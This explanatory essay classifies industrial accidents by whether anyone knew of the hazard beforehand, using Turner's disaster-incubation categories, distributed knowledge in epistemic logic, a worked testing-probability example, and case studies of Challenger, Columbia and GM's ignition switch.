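# Hazards Someone Knew About and Hazards No One Knew About: Two Kinds of Accident, and Which Kind AI-Designed Systems Would Have

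## What separates a hazard someone knew about from a hazard no one knew about?

In some accidents, somebody had already noticed the danger, but the people who tested or ran the system did not know about it. In others, nobody had discovered it. Sociologists, engineers and official investigators have studied the difference since the 1970s, because the remedies have little in common. If somebody knew, an organization can try to fix whatever kept the knowledge from the people who needed it. Only more testing, research or caution could have helped if nobody knew. The same question arises for systems that an AI designs, where people may not have the knowledge at all.

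Two invented cases show how alike these accidents can look. In the first, a firm makes controllers for the ammonia refrigeration plant in cold stores. The controller can be in any of 100,000 operating states, each a combination of temperature, pressure, valve positions, power supply and stage of the defrost cycle. In one of these states, if the power dips at a certain point in the defrost, the controller restarts with a drain valve open and ammonia escapes into the room where people pack food. The programmer who wrote the restart routine noticed this, recorded it in her own notes and meant to fix it in the next version. The test laboratory received the controller, the manual and the specification, ran 1,000 tests without a failure and approved the product. Forty cold stores installed it. In the fourth month, the power dipped at that point in a defrost at one of the stores, and the escaping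 ammonia killed a packer.

A second firm makes the same controller, with identical code and the same manual. Its laboratory runs the same tests with the same result, and a packer dies in the same way. The only difference is that the first firm's programmer noticed what the restart routine does at that point in the defrost and wrote it in a notebook, while no one at the second firm noticed it.

A *hazard* is a feature of a system that can cause serious harm under some condition, such as the restart with the drain valve open. A *design fact* is a fact about how a system is built or behaves that a tester would need to know to test for the hazard. *Testers* are the people responsible for finding hazards before the system is used, including certifiers, safety reviewers and laboratory staff. *Operators* run the system afterwards. A person can know a design fact without seeing the hazard in it.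 For example, a technician might know that the drain valve opens on restart and think of it as a convenience.

### What "it was known" leaves out

After an accident, someone usually says that the danger was known. That statement is incomplete without details of who knew what, since when, and whether they understood that it was dangerous.

Risk researchers have faced the question of whose knowledge counts while arguing over black swans, Nassim Taleb's name for extreme events that nobody expects and everybody explains afterwards. *There is no such thing as a black swan process incident*, by Amyotte, Margeson and colleagues, uses the risk researcher Terje Aven's definition, in which such an event is a surprise relative to the knowledge of "persons to be specified". The paper also collects process-safety specialists' conflicting judgments of six industrial disasters. Murphy and Conner called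 the 2010 Macondo oil well blowout a black swan in 2012 and took the opposite view a year later. They also called the Fukushima nuclear accident a black swan, but another specialist, Mannan, did not. Amyotte and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in what the observers know.

They argue that no accident in the process industries deserves the name, since warning signs always come first and a knowledgeable person would recognize them. This is persuasive for the pipe that burst at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, in 2012, after corrosion had thinned it. Earlier inspections at the refinery, failures at other refineries and a 2006 bulletin from the US Chemical Safety Board had all pointed to that kind of corrosion. Whether the claim holds in general depends on whose knowledge counts. If we include every chemist and every archive in the world, almost nothing surprises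 everybody, but the same accident can completely surprise the people who tested the plant where it happened.

The explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005 shows why it also matters when people knew something and exactly what they knew. One of its causes was a belief that cold gasoline vapor could not explode in the open air. Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer, later pointed out that similar explosions had happened in Newark, New Jersey, in 1983, at St. Herblain in France in 1991 and in Italy in 1995. The fact that such vapor could explode had therefore been on record for more than twenty years, but only from explosions elsewhere. To have known about the hazard at Buncefield, a person would have had to know of those explosions and also know that the depot could produce such a cloud of vapor.

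The hardest part to settle is whether people understood the danger, because two colleagues can look at the same number and disagree. *Organizational disasters* (Choo, 2008) describes the case of Vioxx, an arthritis drug that more than 80 million patients took before its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004. A Merck trial published in 2000 had found that patients on Vioxx were four times as likely to have a heart attack or stroke as patients on a rival drug, naproxen. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart, but the company's chief scientist had written to colleagues that the cardiovascular risks "are clearly there". The number was public, but the company did not treat it as knowledge of a hazard.

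### Turner's study of information before disasters

The British sociologist Barry Turner made the first systematic attempt to sort such cases. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, Turner (1976) compared the public inquiries into three major disasters and found recurring causes: institutions held rigid beliefs, let a conspicuous problem distract them from a larger one, neglected complaints from outsiders, and played down the danger as it emerged. His book *Man-Made Disasters* followed in 1978. According to Choo, Turner analyzed 84 accident inquiry reports that the British government published over eleven years.

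Turner wanted to know what stops people from getting and using the warnings that would have prevented a disaster. He sorted the information they had lacked into four categories, which Tombs (1990), in *Piper Alpha*, sets out:

- information that is completely unknown;
- information that people have noted but not fully appreciated;
- information that somebody has, but that no one brings together with other information in time to see its significance;
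- information that was available, but that people could not appreciate because their existing ways of understanding had no place for it.

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, in a summary quoted in Ansell's *Disaster Incubation*, adds a fifth item to these, the failure to pass bad news up to senior managers. In such an organization, someone knows both the fact and what it means, but the people with the power to act know neither. Tombs draws attention to a harsher case that Turner mentioned but did not explore, in which someone "wilfully withheld" information. Tombs gives data on the health effects of asbestos and pesticides as examples.

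Turner called the time before a disaster the incubation period. In his scheme, as the retrospective *Barry Turner* describes it, a community starts with accepted beliefs about its hazards and takes precautions based on them. During incubation, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate unnoticed. Then a precipitating event, often a trivial one, exposes them and the disaster begins. In the three cases in Turner's first paper, these events had accumulated for years. He included only events that people failed to perceive or misperceived. If the sole cause was a wrong response to a warning that somebody had recognized, he thought the result was more likely to be an ordinary accident than a disaster. The programmer in the first refrigeration case therefore fits his scheme badly, because she perceived the hazard correctly and the problem was that no one else did.

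Turner's evidence is limited because inquiries follow disasters. The 84 inquiry reports he used include no organization that had the same muddled information and avoided disaster, so they can show that each category of missing information occurs, but not how often an unappreciated warning leads to harm. The American sociologist Charles Perrow made this objection to accident investigations in general, in a passage that *Barry Turner* reproduces. He credited Turner with a related objection, that an investigation gives a clear outline to a problem that was shapeless at the time. Turner himself warned against judging decision-makers too harshly in hindsight.

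### Six steps from withheld to undiscoverable

Turner's categories, with the additions from Hopkins and Tombs, can be arranged by how close the knowledge came to the tester.

| Step | Who knows what before the accident | What would have shown the tester the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Someone knows of the hazard and decides not to tell | A different decision |
| Not passed on | Someone knows, and nobody decides to hide it, but it does not travel | A channel, or a question to the right person |
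| Discounted | The fact reaches people who could act, and they judge it harmless | A hearing for whoever judged otherwise |
| Unassembled | Different people hold facts that together reveal the hazard, and no one has combined them | One person with all the facts |
| Unknown but findable | No one holds enough facts, though methods of the day could supply them | More tests, or better-aimed ones |
| Unknown and not findable | No method of the day would reveal it | New science, or the accident itself |

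Piper Alpha, the North Sea oil platform that exploded on July 6, 1988, is an example of several of these at once. The operators on duty did not know that a relief valve was missing from one of the pump systems, because nobody had told them at the six o'clock shift handover. That hazard belongs under "not passed on". Diane Vaughan, who studied NASA, called the general phenomenon structural secrecy, in which an organization's ordinary structure and procedures hide information without anyone meaning to hide it. Tombs also reports a claim that, four months before the explosion, an engineering manager had described the platform's fire defenses as useless in a memo to the company, Occidental. If so, the manager knew, the recipients discounted what he wrote, and the crew may never have heard of it. Tombs was writing before the public inquiry had reported, partly from newspaper accounts of its hearings,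 so his details are more useful as illustrations than as findings.

A better-documented example of discounting comes from Barings, the London bank that collapsed in 1995. In mid-1994, internal auditors objected that Nick Leeson, in Singapore, both traded and kept the books on his trades. Choo notes that the chief executive of the investment bank and several other senior officers saw the auditors' report. By February 1995 they had not separated the two jobs.

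The standard example of unassembled knowledge is the summer of 2001. An FBI agent in Phoenix wrote to colleagues about a possible effort by Bin Laden to send students to American flight schools, and the following month the Minneapolis office detained Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student whom it suspected of planning a hijacking. Choo classifies the case as a blind spot, because intelligence officials generally expected an attack overseas. Both readings are defensible, and they can both be true, because a fixed belief is one reason people fail to connect two reports. Turner called the wider condition a "variable disjunction of information". In his description, quoted in Management Issues, several parties work on one problem but cannot obtain precisely the same information about it, so they interpret it differently.

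As these cases show, the same hazard can be on different steps for different people. Whether someone knew depends on the highest step that applies to anyone. The boundary between "withheld" and "not passed on" depends on a person's intention, which investigators can rarely observe and which the person has good reason to describe favorably. Pidgeon and O'Leary (2000), in *Man-made disasters*, name two common barriers to learning from disasters: difficulties with information, and blame and organizational politics. Someone who expects blame may never get round to reporting a hazard.

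Turner's fourth category, information that has no place in existing thought, does not fit any single step. Tombs groups it with the completely unknown, as something no one can eradicate in the short term. Tombs is right when a whole science lacks the concept. Such cases are close to what the sociologist John Downer calls epistemic accidents, in which a technical belief was reasonable at the time but turned out to be false. At Buncefield, however, counterexamples to the belief about cold vapor had already been published. When an organization lacks a concept that the wider profession has, reading or an outside reviewer can supply it.

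### Knowledge that a group has and no member has

Unassembled knowledge doesn't fit easily into either kind of accident, since it is odd to say either that someone knew or that the knowledge did not exist. Epistemic logic, the formal study of who knows what, describes this situation precisely. A group has *distributed knowledge* of a statement if the statement follows from everything its members know, pooled. As Halpern and Moses (1990) explain in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, someone who knew everything that each member knows would know the statement.

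A third version of the refrigeration case fits the definition. The programmer, A, knows that after a power dip in mid-defrost the controller restarts with the drain valve open (p), but she does not know where the drain leads. The pipework engineer, B, has never seen the restart routine and does not know p, but he knows that if p is true, ammonia can reach the packing room (q). Neither of them knows q, though both would learn it if they talked for five minutes.

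Halpern and Moses arrange such states of knowledge in a hierarchy. At the top is common knowledge, where everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Below it comes the state in which everyone knows the fact, then the state in which someone does, then distributed knowledge, and at the bottom the fact is merely true. Each level implies those beneath it. With q as the hazard, the two kinds of accident separate cleanly:

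- Someone knows q: the accident comes from a hazard someone knew about, whether that person withheld it, failed to pass it on or met with disbelief.
- The group has distributed knowledge of q and no member knows it: the hazard is unassembled.
- q is true and does not follow from what the group knows: the hazard is unknown. The hierarchy does not divide this level further, since whether a hazard is findable depends on what tests people could have run, and the logic covers only what they already know.

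Only truths count as knowledge in this logic, so a manager who discounts p, having read about it and wrongly believed it harmless, does not know q. Someone still knew about the hazard if the engineer who warned him understood the danger, but no one knew if everyone who saw p thought it harmless, even if the memo describing it circulated widely.

Halpern and Moses use the term *fact discovery* for the step from a group having distributed knowledge of a fact to at least one member knowing it. Their example is deadlock in a computer network, where each process waits for another and none can move. Each machine has a record of its own waiting, but the deadlock can only be deduced from the combined records, so a detection program has to collect them before any one machine can know about it. A safety review that puts A and B in one room combines what they know in the same way.

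The definition is risky to apply to organizations as it stands because it counts knowledge that members could combine, even if they never do. Galimullin and Kuijer (2025) stress this hypothetical quality in *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge*. They compare twelve versions of the definition, which differ, for example, in whether members share what they know in sentences or in some other way, and in whether all of them must learn the result or only one. A fitter may recognize a failing valve by its sound but be unable to write down what he hears. What he can't state counts as distributed knowledge only if the definition allows sharing by means other than sentences, and testers who receive only documents will not get it.

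*Group knowledge and individual introspection* (2023) argues that the usual formal definition of distributed knowledge gives unsatisfactory results when members of a group differ in how well they reason. Facts can imply a hazard through a chain of inference too long for anyone in the group to follow. Taken literally, the definition would count every consequence of the drawings and the physics textbooks as distributed knowledge, and hardly any hazard would remain unknown. The label "unassembled" is therefore useful only for facts whose danger a competent colleague would see soon after getting them all. If seeing the danger would take a month of simulation, the hazard was unknown but findable.

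### What a disclosed fact is worth to a tester

For the packer who dies it makes no difference which step the hazard was on. For the tester it makes a very large one, and the refrigeration case allows a calculation. The hazard appears in 1 of 100,000 operating states. Suppose that the laboratory picks states at random, that each is equally likely, and that it always recognizes the leak when it hits the right one. A single test then misses with probability 1 − 0.00001, and the chance that at least one of 1,000 tests finds the hazard is

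1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1000 ≈ 0.00995, or about 1%.

A tester who doesn't know about the hazard would need about 69,000 tests for an even chance of finding it, and about 300,000 for a 95% chance. A tester whom the programmer has told about it needs only one test.

On the same figures, a clean test record is only weak evidence that the controller is safe. If a tester starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that it contains a hazard of this size, 1,000 tests without a failure lower her estimate only to 49.75%, by Bayes' rule. Ordinary use covers far more states. If each of the forty cold stores enters a fresh random state once an hour, together they go through 960 a day and reach the dangerous one every 104 days on average.

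Real testers concentrate on start-ups, shutdowns, failed sensors and interrupted power rather than picking states at random, because they know from experience that problems are common there. They are already using facts about design, but general ones rather than facts about the particular system. How much a hint helps depends on how far it narrows the search. A hint that halves the number of suspect states raises the chance of finding the hazard only from 1% to 2%. But if a hint that the problem lies somewhere in the restart during defrost leaves 500 states, the laboratory can check them all with half of its 1,000 tests. The programmer could have given that hint without disclosing the hazard, or even recognizing it, by mentioning which part of her code she was least sure of.

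A disclosed fact helps the tester only if the tester can pick it out. Turner found that people sometimes failed to use information they already had because, as Choo summarizes, it was buried in a mass of irrelevant material or arrived only at the moment of crisis. If the programmer's note had reached the laboratory as one line among 100,000 others, all equally plausible as warnings, the tester would have been picking lines at random instead of picking states at random, with the same odds of finding the hazard.

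## How did NASA's structure hide what its engineers knew about Challenger?

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, and all seven people aboard died. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, had advised NASA not to launch, because they feared the boosters' rubber seals would not work in the cold. Four senior officials, including the launch director and the head of the shuttle program, later testified that they had known nothing of these objections.

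The fullest official account, the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), blamed managers for containing the problem instead of reporting it. Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), summarizes a study that drew on an archive of more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents. She argues instead that nobody set out to hide anything, and that NASA's normal ways of working kept the people at the top from learning of the danger.

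### The joint and the cold

Each booster was a steel tube assembled from segments. At each joint, a lip on one segment fitted into a slot on the next, and two rubber O-rings ran around the tube to seal the gap, a primary and a secondary that served as its backup. Putty shielded the rings from the hot gas inside. At ignition, the rising pressure was supposed to push on the putty and compress the air behind it, which would force the primary ring into the gap.

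In a 1977 test, Thiokol filled a case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The company's engineers had calculated that the pressure would close the gap, but the pressure opened it by as much as 0.052 inches. The rubber therefore had to spring outward fast enough to stay in contact with the moving metal, and the secondary ring could lose contact altogether. According to the Rogers Commission, Thiokol's engineers did not think this would cause significant problems. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, wanted a new design.

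Cold rubber is stiff and springs back slowly. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, compared sealing with it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. In 1985 Thiokol measured the effect by squeezing an O-ring between metal plates and moving the plates apart roughly as the joint would open. At 100°F the ring kept contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. They thought that in flight the secondary ring would seal during the first 0.17 seconds after ignition but had only a slight chance of sealing after 0.33 seconds.

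These facts emerged over nine years, and some traveled much further than others.

| Date | What people learned | How far it went |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | The joint opens under pressure | Engineers at Thiokol and Marshall |
| 1978–79 | Marshall engineers object to the design and warn of "catastrophic failure" | Their superiors at Marshall, but apparently not Thiokol |
| November 1981 | Hot gas erodes an O-ring in flight for the first time | Thiokol and Marshall, but not the top-level review before the next flight |
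| December 1982 | Marshall stops classifying the secondary ring as a dependable backup | The officials then running the shuttle program, who signed a waiver |
| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, at 53°F, soot gets past primary rings in both boosters | Thiokol and Marshall |
| February 1985 | Thiokol reports that cold makes such leaks more likely | Marshall, but not the top-level review two weeks later |
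| August 1985 | Thiokol sends Marshall the results of its cold tests | Marshall |

On July 31, 1985, Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, about a failure in the joint at a booster's nozzle. He warned that if the same thing happened in a joint between segments, the result would be "a catastrophe of the highest order".

### The teleconference of January 27

NASA postponed the January 27 launch to the next morning because of crosswinds. Forecasters expected temperatures in the low twenties overnight. At two that afternoon, the mission's managers discussed what the cold might do to the launch pad's drains, eyewash stations and fire suppression system, but nobody mentioned the O-rings. Half an hour later, in Utah, Thiokol's Robert Ebeling gathered Boisjoly and other engineers, who were alarmed that the launch would be far colder than anything in their data.

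After a short call early that evening, Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, thought Thiokol wanted a delay and urged his superior, Stanley Reinartz, to alert Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle program from Houston. Reinartz thought Thiokol was only raising questions. He later confirmed to the Rogers Commission that it was his decision not to alert Aldrich.

The main call began at 8:45, with 34 people taking part in Utah, Alabama and Florida. Thiokol's engineers went through about fourteen charts, a few of them handwritten. Lund then presented their conclusion that NASA should not launch with the O-rings below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous flight.

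Marshall's managers objected. George Hardy, the deputy director of engineering there, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters, argued that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch. The existing rules, he told the Rogers Commission, set a minimum air temperature of 31°F but no limit for the joints. Someone else pointed out that soot had also got past an O-ring the previous October, at 75°F. When people on the call asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

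The data to do so existed. That night the managers compared only the flights on which O-rings had suffered damage, and among those there was no obvious pattern between 53°F and 75°F. The Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights. Of the 20 launches at 66°F or above, three had damage in the joints between segments, while all four launches at 63°F or below did. If temperature made no difference, and the seven damaged flights fell at random among the 24, the chance that all four of the coldest would be among them is the number of ways to choose four flights from the seven, divided by the number of ways to choose four from the 24:

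35 / 10,626 ≈ 0.3%.

This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because nobody fixed the dividing line before looking at the data. But it is the kind of number Boisjoly lacked. Vaughan notes that two Commission investigators, neither an engineer, made the comparison after the accident, and that no one in the group working on the boosters had thought of it.

Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programs, asked for five minutes off the line, but the discussion in Utah lasted half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against the launch again, using a sketch of the joint and photographs of the soot, and stopped when they saw they weren't persuading anyone. Jerald Mason, the senior vice president, said it had to be a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and another vice president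 then decided among themselves to recommend launching, and Kilminster read out the recommendation at about eleven. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and no one spoke.

Half an hour later, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about rough seas that could stop ships from recovering the boosters, but they did not mention the O-rings. At five in the morning they told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and that the engineers had resolved it. Lucas was outside the chain of command for launches and told no one else. Challenger lifted off at 11:38 with its joints at 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight. The Rogers Commission traced the accident to the seals between the two lower segments of the right booster.

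### Structural secrecy

Vaughan attributes Aldrich's and the others' ignorance to structural secrecy, which also affected the shift handover on Piper Alpha. She defines it as the way "the structure of organizations and their regulatory relations impedes knowledge and understanding" of what people do at work. She thinks all organizations have the conditions that produce it.

Specialization was one reason the engineers' knowledge stayed hidden. People in a large organization cannot watch each other's work, and each group has a technical language that outsiders struggle to follow even when they have the documents. This problem had grown worse at NASA since the moon program of the 1960s, because the agency had contracted out more work and many of its engineers now spent their time overseeing companies. Budgets also went through separate channels. In 1985, when Marshall sought to buy new booster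 casings to test changes to the joint, it arranged the money directly with headquarters. Aldrich told the Rogers Commission that if the request had come through his office, he would have realized something was going on.

Reports also lost detail on their way up. In the flight readiness review, a series of meetings before each flight, contractors certified their parts to project managers at Marshall and other centers, who reported to Aldrich, who reported to Jesse Moore, the headquarters official in charge of spaceflight. On February 8, 1985, Thiokol gave Marshall its most detailed analysis yet of the O-ring damage, including the warning about low temperature. According to the Rogers Commission, the top-level review on February 21 included only a single reference to the damage, describing it as acceptable because of "limited exposure time and redundancy". Redundancy meant that the secondary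 ring would work if the primary failed, an assumption Marshall had officially dropped in 1982.

Reviewers received information about all of the shuttle's 60 million parts, so some shortening was unavoidable. Vaughan points out that rules requiring wide distribution of information can leave people knowing less, because they can't read everything they receive. NASA's senior officials relied on spoken briefings instead. But reading the paperwork would not have alerted them to the O-ring problem, because the several inches of paper that made up the reviews for Challenger's flight did not mention it.

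It is strange that the joint problem did not come up at the readiness review, because Marshall had a formal system for tracking problems. In July 1985, after the damage to the nozzle joint, Mulloy had imposed a launch constraint, which meant that managers had to resolve or justify the problem before each flight. He waived it six times in a row before Challenger, and neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about the constraint or the waivers. In December, at Marshall's request, Thiokol proposed closing the problem, although nobody had fixed it. Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that the problem was left out of the review because staff had marked it closed by mistake. The dates only partly support him, because the entry that declared the problem closed is from January 23, eight days after the top-level review. The only earlier entry, from December, recorded that Thiokol's proposal had arrived.

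NASA also had safety panels inside and outside the agency, and its readiness reviews were deliberately hostile, with people from other departments looking for flaws. But these overseers depended on the engineers at Marshall and Thiokol for tests and calculations. Though they could attack the analyses they were shown, they had little chance of noticing what those analyses left out. After the accident, a U.S. House committee wrote, in a passage Vaughan quotes, that a readiness review could not be expected to stop a flight over a flaw that the project's own managers had already judged acceptable.

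The same obstacles were present on the night of the teleconference. There was no video, so people in Florida and Alabama could not see the faces of the engineers in Utah. While Thiokol's line was on mute, they could not learn that those engineers still objected. The engineers did not know that people at the other two sites expected NASA to stop the launch.

### How the damage became normal

Structural secrecy explains why outsiders didn't know about the danger, but not why the engineers and managers who worked with the boosters every day, and saw the burned rings themselves, kept recommending launches. Vaughan explains this with a second concept, normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept an anomaly as normal because earlier cases did no harm.

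At first nobody expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. When it did, engineers looked for a cause and worked out how much damage a ring could survive. By 1984 they had calculated that a jet of gas could erode at most 0.090 inches, and laboratory tests showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing, a margin of about 5%. After a flight in April 1985, they found that 0.171 inches had eroded from the primary ring in a nozzle joint. They concluded that this ring had never sealed and that the leak check had missed the fault because its pressure was too low, so they raised the pressure. Thiokol and NASA knew that a stronger leak check blew holes in the putty and exposed the rings to more hot gas, but they accepted this to be sure that the rings sealed.

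What look in retrospect like clear warnings reached these people, Vaughan argues, as mixed, weak or routine signals:

- A mixed signal is a warning followed by reassurance. After the first erosion in 1981, no recovered booster had damage in the joints between segments until February 1984.
- A weak signal is ambiguous, or seems unlikely to recur. The cold launch of January 1985 followed what Thiokol called the worst temperature change in Florida's history, and the soot at 75°F that October made the role of cold harder to see.
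- A routine signal comes so often that people stop treating it as news. Aldrich found that after early 1985 the readiness reviews mentioned O-ring erosion only as another instance that was of no concern.

Vaughan writes that most launches had no booster anomalies, which fits the early flights better than the later ones. In the Rogers Commission's table of flights, 12 of the 15 launches from February 1984 to mid-January 1986 have some sign of heat or hot gas at the O-rings in the nozzle or between segments. Clean flights had become rare, so if the engineers still found the damage acceptable, habit must explain that more than ambiguous evidence does.

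Normalization also affected how senior officials interpreted the facts that reached them. At the top-level review in March 1984, headquarters knew that O-rings were eroding and approved the next flight anyway, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". In August 1985, managers from Thiokol and Marshall showed headquarters the whole history of the damage. They called the lack of a good secondary seal "most critical" and asked for faster work on a solution, but advised that it was safe to keep flying if the joints passed certain checks. Because Marshall did not classify erosion as an anomaly, it did not file the anomaly reports that would have gone to Aldrich's office.

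### Mistake or gamble?

The Commission judged the managers more harshly. It found that Marshall's managers tended to keep potentially serious problems to themselves, and that Thiokol's management had reversed its position, against its own engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, says the Commission believed that managers at both organizations had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. The usual explanation for their decision to go ahead is pressure to keep to the schedule. NASA had won approval for the shuttle by promising many flights a year, with commercial satellites helping to pay for them, so delays were costly.

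Much of the evidence for this account comes from Thiokol. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, alerted the Rogers Commission to the teleconference, according to the Online Ethics Center. He testified that Thiokol "was directed to reassess" its data because NASA would not accept the 53°F limit. Mulloy denied giving any such direction. Boisjoly said that managers normally had to prove a launch was safe, but that night the engineers had to prove it was not. Lund said much the same about his own change of mind, and added that he had not noticed the reversal until days later. Mason, who had asked Lund to think as a manager instead of an engineer, said that the comments from Marshall made little difference to his own thinking.

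Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan explains the accident by culture rather than power. The half hour that Thiokol spent off the line is the best evidence for his view. The two engineers who objected most strongly could not get the managers to listen, four managers made the decision, and no one polled the engineers. A shared belief that the risk was acceptable can't explain this, because the engineers no longer believed it was acceptable to launch in the cold. When McDonald kept arguing after the call, he was told that the decision was not his concern.

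Vaughan argues that the pressure affected engineers as well as managers, and that it shaped what seemed reasonable to them before they consciously weighed anything. Thiokol's engineers set their own deadline that evening because expensive preparations at the launch pad would begin at midnight. In their hurry they sent charts they had not checked together, and NASA's managers found errors that contradicted the engineers' argument. Vaughan also maintains that the actions the Commission treated as violations of NASA's rules complied with them, and that the disaster was therefore a mistake rather than misconduct. By her account, all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the call expecting more damage to the boosters but no catastrophe. If so, it is difficult to accuse the managers of knowingly risking seven lives.

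Several details in the Commission's report support her. McDonald himself had signed the December request to close the O-ring problem. Brian Russell, another Thiokol engineer who was worried about the cold, had drafted the case for closing it, and when the Commission asked him why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Hardy's refusal to overrule the contractor suggests that he was not determined to launch no matter what. Mulloy openly told the Commission that he had kept the matter from Aldrich because he thought it should be decided at his own level, and that he still thought so.

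Vaughan's statement that no rule violations occurred is hard to reconcile with the Rogers Commission's findings. NASA's requirements for reporting problems obliged Marshall to take launch constraints to Aldrich's level, but Aldrich never heard of this one. Structure also doesn't fully explain Reinartz's silence, since his own deputy had advised him to alert Aldrich and he decided against it. Vaughan's theory is strongest on the years before 1986, when NASA kept flying with a joint that some of its own engineers had condemned in the 1970s, and weaker on the night before the launch, when a few people with authority made identifiable choices.

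The disagreement has practical consequences. If managers knowingly took the risk, the threat of punishment might deter others from taking similar risks. Vaughan argues that the threat will not deter people who believe they are following the rules and that no harm will result.

On either account, someone knew about the hazard. Boisjoly had described it six months earlier, and he could know that the joint might kill a crew without being certain that it would do so the next morning. On the six-step scale, the managers who heard the engineers' objections discounted the hazard and did not pass it on to Aldrich, Moore or the launch director. If Reinartz or Mulloy kept quiet to protect the launch, the hazard was "withheld" instead, and much of the disagreement between Vaughan and her critics is about that distinction. The statistical link between cold and damage was unassembled, because NASA and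 Thiokol had every number they needed but nobody had put them in one chart.

### Columbia

Seventeen years later, NASA lost another shuttle, Columbia. In January 2003, 81.7 seconds after launch, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing at about 500 miles per hour. Cameras recorded the impact. While Columbia was in orbit, worried engineers asked for high-resolution pictures from Defense Department satellites to judge the damage. NASA's managers refused because they had concluded, without adequate data, that the wing would need only routine repairs after landing. On February 1, during the return to Earth, hot gas entered the wing through a breach and the shuttle disintegrated, killing its crew of seven.

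Vaughan recounts in *NASA Revisited* (2006) that foam had hit the shuttle on every mission, and that NASA had repeatedly called it an acceptable risk without properly analyzing the hazard. The day after the Columbia accident, the program manager held up a piece of foam for reporters and said, "We were comfortable with it." At the end of her book on Challenger, Vaughan had predicted another accident. The board that investigated Columbia hired her, and she wrote chapter 8 of its report, which compares the two accidents and concludes that NASA had not corrected the institutional failures behind Challenger.

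Because she wrote it, the chapter can't count as independent confirmation of her theory. Its evidence is less open to that objection, since the investigators established the history of foam strikes and the refusal of the pictures, and the program manager made his remark before the board had started work. NASA had learned some things from Challenger. In 1986 it had been accused of a cover-up, but this time it had a plan for setting up an outside investigation at once, and it briefed the press daily. But its managers still treated damage that earlier crews had survived as a reason for confidence, and still overrode engineers who were worried but had no proof.

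Columbia has a different place on the scale because its engineers knew less than Thiokol's. Thiokol's engineers believed they knew enough to recommend against a launch, while Columbia's knew about the impact but not the breach and asked for pictures to find out. NASA had long discounted the danger from foam in general, but the breach in that wing was unknown. It could have been found, but managers who thought they already had the answer refused the request.

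## Why do facts held in separate departments fail to come together?

In 2014 General Motors recalled about 2.6 million small cars because the ignition key could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which stopped the engine and disabled the airbags. Some GM engineers had known since 2002 that the key turned too easily, and others knew that the airbags would not inflate unless the key was in "run". Anyone who put these two facts together could easily have seen the danger, but GM took about a decade to do so. For most of that time the people investigating the cars did not understand the danger themselves, unlike Roger Boisjoly at Thiokol, who understood what the O-rings could do but failed to persuade his managers.

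*Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) gives the fullest account of the case. GM hired Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to explain the delay. His team interviewed more than 230 people and collected more than 41 million documents.

### A committee that was supposed to notice

A spring-loaded plunger inside the ignition switch holds the key in position. GM's specification called for a torque, or twisting force, of 20 newton-centimeters, plus or minus 5, to move the key out of "run", according to slides that General Motors (2014) prepared before the recall. McSwain Engineering, an outside firm, measured 9.24 on a switch from 2005 and 17.57 on a new replacement (*General Motors Ignition Switch*, 2014). With as little resistance as the 2005 switch had, a heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn the key to "accessory". The engine then died,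 the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash, because GM had designed them to work only with the key in "run".

According to CTV News, Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer in charge of the switch, approved it in February 2002 although the supplier had said it did not meet the specification. Anton Valukas told a US Senate committee that the people who investigated the Chevrolet Cobalt, one of the models with this switch, did not learn of that decision until 2013 (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014). But they could see that something was wrong, because customers, journalists and GM's own employees were reporting engines that stalled on the road.

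On February 28, 2005, GM advised dealers to tell customers about the problem and suggest that they take unnecessary items off their key chains. The next day, the Vehicle and Process Integration Review committee received a presentation with two "best solutions", neither of which improved the switch. Valukas explains that the committee included engineers from across the vehicle's systems so that someone would recognize when a problem in one part affected another. GM already had the obvious remedy for facts being scattered across departments, and it failed in this case.

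GM failed to connect the stalls with the airbags largely because its engineers had classified the stalls as an annoyance to customers instead of a danger, so the committees debated whether a repair was worth the money. GM even rejected a change to the head of the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car, according to the Justice Department, in *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*. In a discussion about cost, an airbag specialist has little reason to mention what the airbags do when the key moves. Someone would have had to ask what else stops working, and people who think they have a convenience problem are unlikely to ask. GM made the question even less likely by leaving "stall" out of a later bulletin to dealers, since it was a "hot" word that could suggest a safety issue, as MPR News reported in *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM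 recall woes* (2014).

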